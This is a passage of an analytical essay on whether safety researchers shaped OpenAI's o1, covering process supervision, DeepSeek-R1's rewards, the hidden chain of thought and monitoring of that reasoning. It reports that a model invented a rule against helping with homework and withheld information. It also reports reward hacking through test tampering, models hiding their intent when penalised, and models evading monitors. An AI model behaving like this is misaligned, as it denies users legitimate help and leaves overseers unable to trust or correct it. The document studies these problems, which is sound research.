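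Many safety researchers change employers without changing fields. Irving left DeepMind to become chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, then co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview. Tomek Korbak worked on honesty training at Anthropic and on safety cases at the same UK institute before going to OpenAI to monitor AI agents for misalignment, according to MATS's *Tomek Korbak*. Andrea Vallone, whom OpenAI credits for safety research on o1, has joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Such moves can spread a safety practice, such as a way of monitoring chains of thought, from one company to another, but they come far too late to explain why OpenAI built o1.

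People who had built o1 also moved to other companies. Izmailov contributed to the reasoning models Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 at Anthropic and spent a short time at xAI. Shengjia Zhao, who led the work on GPT-4's reward model and was a foundational contributor to o1, became chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to *Yang Song*, the personal page of the Yang Song listed in the GPT-4 credits.

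These later moves make comparisons between companies less informative. People from the o1 project joined Anthropic and Meta, so if those two companies and OpenAI all train models that reason in readable language, the new hires could have brought the practice with them. The similarity therefore doesn't show that each company developed the practice independently, or that the safety case persuaded each of them separately. DeepSeek would be a better comparison, provided that none of its researchers had worked at OpenAI, so their work histories should be checked too.

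## Judging what the labs and their researchers say

A career history can show that someone had a chance to influence a decision, but outsiders have to rely on what people say to learn why anyone made it. OpenAI's researchers have talked quite openly about how the company came to build o1, though mostly after the model had succeeded, and some of their accounts are much better evidence than others.

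### Grading a statement about motive

A reason someone wrote down at the time is better evidence than one they recall years later, and it is better still if they gave it before anyone knew how the project would turn out. After a success, people tend to remember having believed in it all along, and a company can pick whichever of its old reasons now sounds best.

The speaker should also have taken part in the decision they describe. Before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Sutskever sent three directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Questioned about the memo under oath in the Musk lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever said that several of his examples came from Murati and that he never checked them with the other people involved (*Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*). One example concerned a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. He had thought he knew what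 happened, but realised in hindsight that he did not. He still considered second-hand knowledge useful, as "an invitation for further investigation". An engineer's account of why executives approved a budget is often also second-hand.

How far to trust a statement also depends on what the speaker gains from it. Sutskever testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that it had grown since he left, and that the company was probably paying his lawyers, so a former employee isn't necessarily a neutral witness. A manager has a reason to stress safety when recruiting safety researchers and performance when talking to investors. A statement is more believable if it goes against the speaker's interests, such as an admission of a mistake.

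Finally, a specific statement is better evidence than a vague one. A colleague could contradict the details in "We hired labellers in January because the alignment team asked us to" (an invented example), whereas "We have always cared about safety" could describe almost any project.

Few statements come from people who both know about a decision first-hand and have little to gain from how it looks. The executives who made the decision usually have the most to gain, and junior staff with less at stake may only have heard about it.

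### What OpenAI's researchers wanted in 2021

The oldest public evidence comes from Giambattista Parascandolo, a foundational contributor to o1 who joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning. In a talk that OpenAI hosted in October 2024, he showed slides from one of his first research meetings at the company. He wanted a general-purpose reasoner, so that developers would not have to train a model separately for every subject, and he proposed simply asking GPT-3 to think.

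One of Parascandolo's problems was about a shop that sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilograms. GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When he asked it to think first, it calculated 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, then added them correctly to get 322. The prompt didn't always help, but across many attempts it raised the share of right answers a good deal.

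Parascandolo made these slides about three years before o1, when he had no success to explain, and he was describing his own work. He said he wanted written steps because they produced better answers, and he didn't give a safety reason. But he chose which slides to show after o1 had come out, for an audience that wanted to hear how it worked, and he might have left out a slide about safety. Also, a new employee can explain why he wanted to do the research, but usually not why the company paid for it.

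Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, was senior enough to know. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a 2025 podcast from the venture capital firm, he recalled the period in 2020 just after OpenAI had trained GPT-3. Researchers were starting to experiment with test-time compute, which means letting a model use more computing power while it answers. According to McGrew, they "really started developing the idea of reasoning" in 2021, after a group of colleagues had left to found Anthropic. (The podcast's summary calls McGrew the former chief technology officer, which was Murati's job, so it is safer to rely on the transcript.)

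When the interviewers asked McGrew why OpenAI had committed to reasoning so early, he called reasoning a missing piece. Most people, he said, can multiply two five-digit numbers with time and a scratch pad, but not on the spot, and GPT-3 had no way to take that time. Ordinary training data couldn't teach the skill, because people publish their conclusions and leave out most of the thinking behind them. A model would have to learn for itself how to use a chain of thought.

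McGrew was recalling events from four years earlier, knowing how well they had turned out. Still, his account agrees with Parascandolo's slides, and he gave it in answer to a question about motive. He also said Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was in the room in 2020 when the plan for the next few years seemed obvious. Some of the people most concerned about safety may therefore have helped with the earliest experiments. If McGrew's dates are right, those who left for Anthropic did not run the work that followed.

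Sutskever's reasons are public only through Noam Brown, who worked on o1. In a 2025 podcast, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown described a conversation with Sutskever. Brown believed that larger models alone would become unaffordable before they reached superintelligence, so developers would also need a way to make models reason, and he expected finding one to take a long time. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought finding it might not be that hard. Brown admits that he was wrong and credits Sutskever, which makes his account more believable. But Brown was still at Meta in late 2022, so he didn't see how OpenAI's work began.

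All of these people wanted more capable AI, and Brown has said that OpenAI's overriding priority was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That goal is compatible with a safety motive. The Superalignment team hoped to automate alignment research, and anyone who shared that hope had a safety reason to want AI that reasons well. Ought had a different argument, which was about letting people check each step. So evidence that OpenAI's leaders cared about safety would not, on its own, show that they had accepted the case for readable reasoning.

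### Two presentations of the same study

OpenAI announced its study of step supervision on May 31, 2023, more than a year before o1. In the first paragraph of the announcement, Lightman, Cobbe, Leike, Sutskever and three others report a record result in mathematics and then an alignment benefit. They go on to call reducing a model's mistakes a critical step towards "building aligned AGI", and they explain the advantages for alignment before presenting the results in detail.

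Less than two months later, Lightman presented the study to an online audience that included many people interested in mathematics. He began with what he called his group's core questions, such as whether language models can do more than match patterns and whether they could ever solve unsolved problems. He gave technical reasons for supervising steps. GPT-4 had learned somewhat more about mathematics than the team expected, writing out the steps improved its answers, and human feedback was a powerful way to shape a model's behaviour, so the team wondered what would happen if people gave feedback on each step. He brought up alignment only after the results, as a possible implication of the project.

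Lightman's talk is better evidence than the announcement of why the mathematics team did the work, because he was on the team and explained its purpose in some detail. The announcement went out in OpenAI's name, and OpenAI lists four contributors to it who had not written the paper, including the company's president, Greg Brockman.

The order of topics is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Lightman had good reason to start with mathematics for that audience, and he repeated the announcement's safety claim that the safer method also performed better. He joined OpenAI around early 2022, after the work on reasoning had begun by McGrew's account, so he may not have known why the company first funded it.

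The announcement also claimed more than the experiment showed. It said that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce a chain of thought that people endorse. But the researchers had used the labels to train only a reward model, and Lightman told his audience that it was still an open question how to use the labels to train a better problem-solver. The sentence in the announcement describes what the method might do for safety if someone took that next step.

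Safety language in a publication can reflect the motive for the work or a justification that someone added afterwards. In a jointly written text, it can easily reflect both. Leike led alignment research and Cobbe had spent years on reward models for mathematics, so they may have agreed to the same sentence for different reasons.

The announcement's main safety argument makes a concern for safety especially hard to separate from a concern for performance. The argument, also made in the paper, is that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, so companies might adopt it for its performance and get "positive alignment side-effects" as well. A committed safety researcher would use this argument to persuade readers who care mostly about performance, but an engineer who only wanted better scores could also add it without giving anything up.

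A team's sacrifices are usually better evidence of its motives than its written statements. If safety was a main motive, we would expect the team to have given up something for it, such as a faster release or a more accurate model. The step labels were very expensive, but the team also expected them to improve results, so the expense is consistent with either safety or performance as the motive.

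Lightman's plans after the study are slightly more useful. He said that human labels did not scale well because the cost kept rising with the number of labels, and that he was already trying to generate data with models instead. He sounds as if he cared more about better reasoning than about having people approve each step. But his example of training with a model's own judgments was Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model to be less harmful, so his interest in replacing human labels does not prove he was indifferent to safety.

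### How the work won its resources

According to Pachocki, the first results that gave OpenAI confidence in scaling up reasoning models came in mid-2023. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, soon after o1's release, three people who worked on the model discussed what had convinced them and the company. The interviewers asked whether they had always been confident that it would work.

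Brown said that OpenAI and many of its leaders were convinced that something in this direction had to work and kept investing despite early setbacks. Akkaya originally expected robotics to lead to AGI, and for a long time did not think the value of reasoning was obvious. Lightman had also been less sure than Brown. He described OpenAI as a company that follows data and pursues a direction once the trends support it.

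Brown's and Lightman's accounts seem to conflict, but they may describe different decisions. Leaders can pay for a small group because they believe in an idea, then wait for results before expanding the group. The reasoning team grew from a dozen people to more than 300, according to the episode description of Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), an interview with the former OpenAI researcher Ashvin Nair.

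Lightman described two results that changed his mind. A model the team trained with a new method scored higher on mathematics tests than any of the purpose-built systems they had tried before. When it got stuck, it also wrote that it had made a mistake and went back to look for another path, which Lightman had doubted a model that predicts one token at a time would ever do. Brown recalled long discussions about how to build in such behaviour. Then they let the model think for longer, at first just as a baseline, and the behaviour appeared without anyone designing it. These may be the results Pachocki remembers, although Lightman and Brown did not date them.

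This matters for Ought's theory that impressive results from process supervision might win over a company like OpenAI by changing its taste in research. The step-supervised system from May 2023 was presumably one of the purpose-built systems that Lightman meant. If so, a method that outperformed it won him over. The earlier system may still have helped the team by showing that progress was possible, and the new method could have used step labels too. But Lightman did not credit step supervision with the breakthrough, although he had led the study of it and would have shared the credit.

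Not everyone at OpenAI was convinced. Brown told Latent Space that many researchers were interested in reasoning and reinforcement learning mainly as a way to get more out of limited training data, because they expected to run out of data before computing power. One colleague, who thought OpenAI was making too much of the discovery, left for a competitor before OpenAI announced o1. The competitor changed its whole research agenda when o1 came out.

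So well-informed people disagreed about how much reasoning was worth, which left room for persuasion. But the debate Brown describes was about data and computing power. The competitor seems to have changed direction because of OpenAI's results. If that is typical, safety researchers influenced other companies' investment mostly through whatever influence they had on OpenAI's. However, the story is third-hand, and Brown did not name the company.

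Brown also described direct contact with safety researchers. At Meta he had worked on Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. A separate reasoning system in Cicero steered what its language model wrote, so people could see what it was trying to do. After its release in late 2022, many researchers told Brown that this approach might be a good way to make such systems safe. So safety researchers clearly did encourage someone who later worked on o1. But they were praising a system he had already built, and his interest in letting AI think for longer came from his research on games. By then OpenAI had been working on reasoning for more than a year, if McGrew's dates are right.

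### What silence about safety is worth

Neither McGrew nor the three researchers gave a safety reason when their interviewers asked about OpenAI's early commitment to reasoning. How much this matters depends on how likely they would have been to mention a safety reason if there had been one.

Suppose that someone who took part would, when asked, mention safety 50% of the time if it was a main reason, and 20% of the time if it wasn't, because it sounds responsible. The chance of silence is 50% in the first case and 80% in the second, so the likelihood ratio is 0.625. Someone who gave the claim a 20% chance beforehand should lower it to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but any reasonable ones would give a modest change in the same direction. A second person's silence would lower the figure further only if it was at least partly independent of the first, and people who worked together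 for years often come to tell the same story.

A researcher's silence about safety is much weaker evidence of their motives when nobody has asked about it. In October 2023, OpenAI hosted a discussion of AI and mathematics with the mathematician Terence Tao (OpenAI, 2023). Sutskever, Pachocki and Daniel Selsam took part, and Mark Chen asked them when a language model would prove a new theorem. Selsam thought this was hard to predict, and that models of that generation would not do it on their own. Sutskever said only that he wouldn't bet against progress in deep learning. Pachocki expected models to help first with proofs that involve checking many cases. None of them mentioned safety, but the question gave them no reason to. If the chance of mentioning it was 5% with a safety motive and 3% without one, the likelihood ratio for not mentioning it is 0.98, which is almost no evidence against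 a safety motive.

Their answers also show how much insiders can leave out. When Pachocki and his colleagues were asked about the future of AI in mathematics, OpenAI already had its first convincing results on reasoning, by his later account, but they did not mention those results. Lightman had been similarly cautious in July, when he said that nobody had conclusive findings on how to improve a large model with data from the same model. He may not have seen the results, they may have come later that summer, or he may not have been able to talk about them.

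OpenAI had a commercial reason to hide a discovery from competitors, but by late 2024 it had little reason to hide that safety had inspired a successful product, which would have been good publicity. Secrecy is therefore less likely to explain why the later interviews don't mention safety as a motive than why a result went unpublished, so the omission is some evidence that safety wasn't the motive.

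Employees may still be careful about what they say on safety. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three disputed the company's account and accused it of putting its interests before safety. The dismissals came too late to explain what anyone said in 2024 or 2025, but they matter for interviews with staff now. People who think the company ignored their advice may be less willing to talk than people whose advice it took. If so, interviews would make safety researchers look more influential than they were.

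### Court records and press reports

Statements under oath and private documents from the time would be better evidence than podcasts. The Musk lawsuit produced both, but in the published excerpts from Sutskever's deposition, nobody asks why OpenAI funded research on reasoning. The lawyers ask about Altman's dismissal, a proposed merger with Anthropic and Sutskever's finances. The excerpts cover 27 pages of a transcript that runs to at least 353.

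This is almost no evidence against a safety motive, since the lawyers were arguing about other things. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that much of Musk's early testimony at the trial was about the founders' search for money and a 2017 plan for a for-profit subsidiary. Other exhibits could still contain something relevant.

Sutskever wrote his 52-page memo in 2023, well before anyone outside OpenAI knew that reasoning models would succeed. One part concerns Pachocki, and Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever and Pachocki both had important roles in the work on reasoning, so this part might show who controlled the research and its computing power. The memo is less likely to explain why anyone wanted reasoning models, because Sutskever wrote it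 to complain about management.

Little has been reported about the earlier projects. In notes to their interview with Brown, the hosts of Latent Space write that Sutskever worked in 2021 on a project code-named GPT-Zero, which explored test-time compute, but they add that nobody has confirmed this. The date would fit McGrew's account. Code names are poor evidence of motive, so the name's resemblance to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go and chess, is at most a weak sign that the idea came from research on games. OpenAI called the o1 project Strawberry because, as far as Lightman knows, someone at the meeting was eating strawberries. A plan or budget request for GPT-Zero would be much more useful, because the people who wrote it would have had to give their reasons before they had any results.

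## Checking whether the models contain what was advocated

OpenAI may never publish a plan for GPT-Zero, but anyone can compare the finished models with what safety researchers asked for. This comparison is a hoop test for the claim about method. If the team behind o1 never rewarded individual steps in training, it can't have taken that method from safety researchers.

Safety researchers had asked for supervised steps and for readable ones, and each request needs its own check.

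### What OpenAI has disclosed about o1's rewards

OpenAI has not published its full training method for o1. It wrote in its announcement that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to think productively. OpenAI (2024) described the training data and how it filtered them in the model's system card, a report on safety testing. It did not explain in either document what the model was rewarded for.

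Outsiders had to guess, and some did so in the comments on *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), a criticism of the model by the safety researcher Abram Demski. One reader thought OpenAI had probably used process supervision. Another pointed out that this seemed to conflict with OpenAI's announcement that it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought. A further suggestion was that OpenAI might have scored steps for how much they helped solve the problem but not for whether they obeyed the company's rules, which would resolve the conflict.

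That was a fair reading in 2024, but Pachocki's later statements make it less likely. He discussed o1's training in a podcast from about March 2026, available in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He said that around the time of the first reasoning models, he and his colleagues realised that their training method did not directly supervise the chain of thought, which mattered only through the quality of the final output. In his September 2026 essay, he added that OpenAI had tried to avoid supervising it directly since o1-preview, the early version of o1 released in September 2024.

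If Pachocki is right, the claim that safety researchers supplied the step rewards for o1 fails the hoop test. He was in a position to know, but he also has an interest in the answer, because OpenAI's case for monitoring its models depends on not having directly trained their reasoning. Still, a false statement would be risky, because several people who built o1 now work for competitors and could contradict him.

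Step labels may still have played a smaller part. On the AIME, o1's score rose from 74% to 93% when it wrote 1,000 solutions to each problem and OpenAI used "a learned scoring function" to rank them. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points when OpenAI used a scoring function and test cases to choose which programs to submit. It would have averaged 156 if OpenAI had submitted programs at random. Lightman's team had built its process reward model for the same job, choosing among finished solutions. OpenAI doesn't say whether the function scored steps or whole solutions. If it scored steps, the method from 2023 contributed to these results without being used to train the model.

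Even people who follow the field closely have confused reinforcement learning on a chain of thought with process supervision. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from January 2025, counted o1's training as weakly good news because its author expected the training to amount to process supervision. After a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, the author withdrew the claim and decided that more training of this kind would be bad news. The confusion is understandable because the training does change the reasoning steps. DeepSeek's published recipe shows how it can do so even when nobody judges those steps.

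### DeepSeek-R1 without step rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two models. The simpler one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from an ordinary language model and went straight into reinforcement learning. It received rewards for answers and code that passed automatic checks, and for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and the algorithm compared the reward of each, $r_i$, with the rewards of the whole group:

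$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

The result, $A_i$, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that solution. Suppose four of the 16 solutions are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. (The format reward drops out if every solution has the right format.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution gets about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Each value applies to the whole text of a solution, so one that reached the right answer by an invalid step, such as simplifying 16/64 by cancelling the sixes, would get the same 1.73 as one with valid steps.

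During this training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The full model, DeepSeek-R1, went through further stages that made its output more readable and the model more useful for general tasks. The table compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier general model, and the December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports.

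| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (programming, percentile among human competitors) | 58.7 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |

DeepSeek's team gave three reasons for dropping process reward models. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because labels from a model may be poor and people cannot label enough steps. Third, a model trained against a reward model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model takes computing power and complicates the rest of training.

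The last reason also applies to outcome reward models, which DeepSeek avoided for its reasoning tasks, so it was partly rejecting trained reward models in general. The team still thought process reward models were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which agrees with Lightman and colleagues' findings.

DeepSeek-R1 weakens the claim about method in two ways. It reached roughly o1's level without step rewards, which makes it more believable that OpenAI didn't use them either. And if OpenAI did use them, they probably made little difference, because rewards for final answers would have produced a similar model.

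The claims about the idea and about resources are harder to test this way. A team may start working on a problem because of one method, then replace it with a better one. DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models before rejecting them, and OpenAI's mathematics team had collected 800,000 step labels before it built o1. The record result from those labels may have helped convince managers that reasoning deserved more funding. We wouldn't expect to find any trace of that in the finished model, even if we had the complete training code.

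DeepSeek-R1's training also included a little process supervision, as Uesato and colleagues used the term. They counted imitation of worked solutions as a process-based method, and DeepSeek-R1 began by imitating thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. But DeepSeek added the examples because people found R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and R1-Zero had already scored nearly as well as R1 on the AIME without them.

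Kimi k1.5 also did without process reward models. Both models date from January 2025, though, so they don't show what developers have done since. DeepSeek objected mostly that judging steps was expensive and unreliable, and both problems should ease as models become better judges.

Longer tasks may also make feedback on steps more attractive. In the March 2026 podcast, Pachocki said that a year-long problem may have a clear test of success at the end, while what to do on the first day remains an open-ended question. Developers therefore have to teach models to evaluate partial progress. Ought made nearly the same point in 2022 about tasks whose outcomes come too late to train on. If a future model uses step rewards for this reason, it would be worth looking for Ought's influence on that model, but this would be little evidence that Ought influenced o1.

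### Readable reasoning came almost free

On the second request, o1 passes the hoop test because it reasons in something close to ordinary English. One chain of thought in the system card contains the sentence "There's no disclaim synergy with real references", but most of that chain is easy enough to follow.

This is weak evidence of influence, because the models would probably have been about as readable if no safety researcher had asked. Models that have learned from human text write human language unless something pushes them away from it. In the system card, OpenAI called chains of thought "far more legible by default" than activations, the numbers inside the network that were previously the only view of a model's thinking.

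But training on outcomes can damage readability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek used the readable examples and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The team kept this reward even though it slightly lowered the model's performance.

That sacrifice would be good evidence of a safety motive if the team had given a safety reason, but it said that people prefer reasoning they can read. A company would have made the same choice whether it wanted to satisfy users or to catch a misbehaving model. A decision to protect the chain of thought as a source of information about the model would be better evidence that safety researchers influenced the design.

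### Why OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought

OpenAI made a decision of that kind when it released o1-preview. It showed users a model-written summary, kept the full chain of thought hidden, and explained why the same day.

OpenAI wrote that if the chain of thought is legible and matches the model's real reasoning, the company can "read the mind" of the model and could one day check its chain of thought for signs of manipulating the user. That only works if the model is free to write what it thinks, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies. It also did not want to show users a chain of thought without that training. OpenAI weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring when it decided to hide the chain of thought, but it didn't rank them.

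In the March 2026 podcast, Pachocki did rank the reasons for hiding the chain of thought. Monitoring was his "primary motivation", and despite some internal discussion, he did not want to consider releasing the model with its chain of thought visible. He argued that if users could see the chain of thought, OpenAI would eventually have to train it to be helpful and harmless, like anything else the company ships, and that it would then reveal less about the model. Hiding it also kept competitors from training their own models on it, a practice known as distillation. Pachocki had not thought of this at first but called it "a big factor as well". In his essay six months later, he described it as a secondary reason.

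Of the three statements, the essay is the weakest evidence because it came out while safety researchers were criticising OpenAI over the legibility of a new model. The podcast predates that dispute. The 2024 announcement is the strongest because OpenAI wrote it at the time and admitted to a commercial motive in the same sentence as the safety motive.

Hiding the chain of thought is poor evidence of a safety motive, because a company worried only about competitors would have hidden it too. Leaving the chain of thought untrained is better evidence. A company gives up little by doing so, since it gains little from polishing text that users never see, but not every developer made the same choice. DeepSeek trained a reward model to recognise unsafe responses and applied it to R1's whole response, including the reasoning. It judged helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere less with the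 reasoning. DeepSeek also released R1 publicly, so anyone could read its chain of thought. This fits Pachocki's argument that a company that shows the reasoning ends up training it.

OpenAI also began to monitor the chains of thought it had protected. For the system card, it used GPT-4o to look for deception in about 100,000 of o1-preview's chains of thought and answers. This monitor was 92% accurate on a small internal test, and it flagged 0.17% of the responses. In about half of the flagged cases, o1-preview had invented a policy, such as a ban on helping with homework, and left out information to comply with it. OpenAI would have had less reason to do this work if it had mentioned monitoring only as cover for a commercial decision.

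Taken together, this is strong evidence that a concern for safety affected o1's design, but weaker evidence that safety researchers did. Pachocki led research at OpenAI and was not a safety researcher in the sense used here. He describes the idea as something "we" realised once the first reasoning models worked, and he doesn't say who suggested it.

Bowen Baker, who is credited for both research and internal red teaming on o1, may have argued within OpenAI for leaving the models' reasoning alone. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI and has written about how to keep chains of thought faithful, would be another good person to ask. A dated message from either of them making that argument to the company would be close to conclusive evidence that safety researchers influenced the design.

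Safety work also affected o1 through deliberative alignment, a method in which OpenAI taught the model to reason about the company's safety rules before answering. On a set of harder harmful prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 71% for GPT-4o to 93% for o1-preview. This method seems to conflict with the promise not to train policy compliance onto the chain of thought. The two are compatible if OpenAI taught the model the rules without basing rewards on the text of its reasoning, but the announcement does not explain this.

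### The objection that o1 was a step backwards

Some safety researchers thought o1 went against what their field had been asking for. Demski argued that models like GPT-4 were more or less doing what they appeared to be doing, and that this was valuable. When someone asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, the text it wrote was, in a weak sense, how it reached the answer. Nobody had trained it to prompt itself in clever ways, so if the steps helped, it was probably because of what they meant.

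The training behind o1 rewards any pattern of text that leads to better answers. The pattern might be better reasoning, or it might be a subtle way for the model to prompt itself that no reader would notice. Demski wrote that o1 could in principle develop a new internal language. Heavier use of reinforcement learning also made it more important to specify the right goal, a task safety researchers had long considered very hard.

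One reader replied that models trained to reason out loud might be safer than the alternatives, provided that their chains of thought stayed faithful after training. Another said that it depended on the alternative, and ranked four designs from safest to most dangerous:

1. Lightly trained language models that developers combine into larger systems.
2. Models trained to write long chains of thought, with measures to keep them faithful.
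3. The same models without such measures, so that the text drifts into a private jargon.
4. Models that do their reasoning in internal numbers and write no text in between.

The reader expected a ranking by capability to be exactly the reverse, and predicted that companies would move down the list while finding reasons to think each step was fine.

Demski agreed with the first reply and called faithful chains of thought perhaps the most promising near-term direction for safety research at the leading companies. So the disagreement was mostly about what to compare o1 with. It was a loss for safety compared with the agents Christiano described in 2023, which belong at the top of the list, but it looks much better compared with a model that reasons without writing anything down. The objection is also evidence about influence, because if o1 had been what safety researchers were asking for, we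 would expect fewer of them to have been dismayed by it.

The replies also contain both remedies that safety researchers have proposed for unfaithful reasoning. One commenter thought process supervision would help, especially if it penalised a model whose answers changed when someone paraphrased its reasoning. But rewarding text merely for being understandable would not be enough, because hidden patterns could survive in text that reads well. Another commenter wanted developers to leave a model's thoughts unpunished, because a model punished for scheming openly may learn to scheme in words that don't sound like scheming.

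### From supervising steps to leaving them alone

OpenAI published experiments on this question in March 2025. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. For example, it might tamper with the tests instead of fixing the code. GPT-4o monitored o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, by reading its chain of thought. This could be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs.

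OpenAI then tried penalising the "bad thoughts" that the monitor found. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that this did not stop most of the misbehaviour, and that the models learned to hide their intent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on the signal one uses for monitoring *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

Ought wanted supervisors to judge every step, and OpenAI's 2023 study presented feedback on steps as both safer and more effective. By 2025, prominent safety researchers were asking developers not to train on the steps at all, which nearly reversed the earlier advice. Some of them had been involved in the 2023 study. Baker co-wrote it and led the 2025 study, which Zaremba, who had encouraged the 2023 team to collect more step labels, also co-wrote.

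The new results do not refute Ought's proposal. Ought wanted to replace rewards for outcomes, but the models in these experiments were still rewarded for good-looking results, which gave them an incentive to hide how they got them. Removing that reward would weaken the incentive, though a model could still learn to write steps that merely score well with the judge. But companies kept the outcome rewards, so supervising the reasoning as well risked making their best evidence of what the models were doing unreliable.

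The reversal makes it easy to claim too much credit. If "safety researchers wanted better reasoning steps" counts as confirmed both when a company supervises the steps and when it refuses to, no model could fail the test. Anyone who claims influence has to say which request they mean and when it was made. o1 fails the test if the request is Ought's from 2022 and passes if the request is to leave the chain of thought alone. But that second request may partly be a result of the models, since Pachocki writes that advances in reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible.

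### From a company's rule to a shared policy

In July 2025, around forty researchers published a position paper on monitoring chains of thought, which they called a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Some worked at competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others at outside organizations such as Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the researchers asked developers to build standard tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, report the results in system cards, and weigh them alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

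OpenAI published tests of this kind in December. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warned that monitorability might not survive changes in training methods and data, or even further scaling, and proposed a way to measure it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes how the company used the tests to study the effects of longer thinking, more reinforcement learning and more pre-training. Baker is again an author, as is Mia Glaese, who came to OpenAI from the circle at DeepMind that had worked on making answers easy to check.

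Safety researchers clearly influenced how OpenAI studies and describes its later reasoning models. The agreement between companies is weaker evidence, because their researchers wrote the position paper together. If several of these companies decline to penalise the chain of thought, they may have adopted the same argument rather than each reaching the conclusion separately. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling other companies' models, so the model could not have acquired a habit of legible reasoning that way, but Microsoft's researchers could still have read the position paper.

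### Whether OpenAI will pay for legible reasoning

OpenAI gave up little by leaving o1's chain of thought alone, so that decision is a weak test of how much the company values the chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a better test. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (2026) that part of the model uses recurrent depth, also called looped Transformers.

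An ordinary reasoning model passes each piece of text through all its layers, writes the next piece, and starts again. A looped model sends its internal numbers through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. These passes are part of the reasoning but leave no text to read. In some studies, looped models performed as well as ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

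Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the first press report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the AI industry's few red lines. Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra, since competitors might take the method further. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how several OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

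Pachocki and several colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the method so that the reasoning would stay legible. If so, OpenAI gave up some efficiency for legibility, which would be better evidence of a safety motive than anything it did with o1. But it also accepted some reasoning that nobody can read. The reader who ranked the four designs in 2024 would probably see Astra as a partial move towards the last one.

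The chain of thought may also be losing value for other reasons. TNW reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor when it tried to evade oversight. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood, wrote that it appeared able to solve hard competition mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had described it as reassuring that models were bad at shaping their own reasoning. By September 2026, Pachocki wrote that they were getting better at it. They could also do more without writing anything down, and their reasoning increasingly overlapped with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise.

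Kokotajlo replied to Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Pachocki has promised more details of Astra's architecture. To judge OpenAI's motives, it would be most useful to know how much cheaper or more capable the model could have been if the company had not limited the loops.

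## Testing what the order of events can show

Safety researchers proposed that AI should reason in written steps years before OpenAI released a model that did so. That order is the simplest argument for their influence, but it is easy to misread because a publication date doesn't show when the work began or who had already heard about it.

### A chronology with three kinds of date

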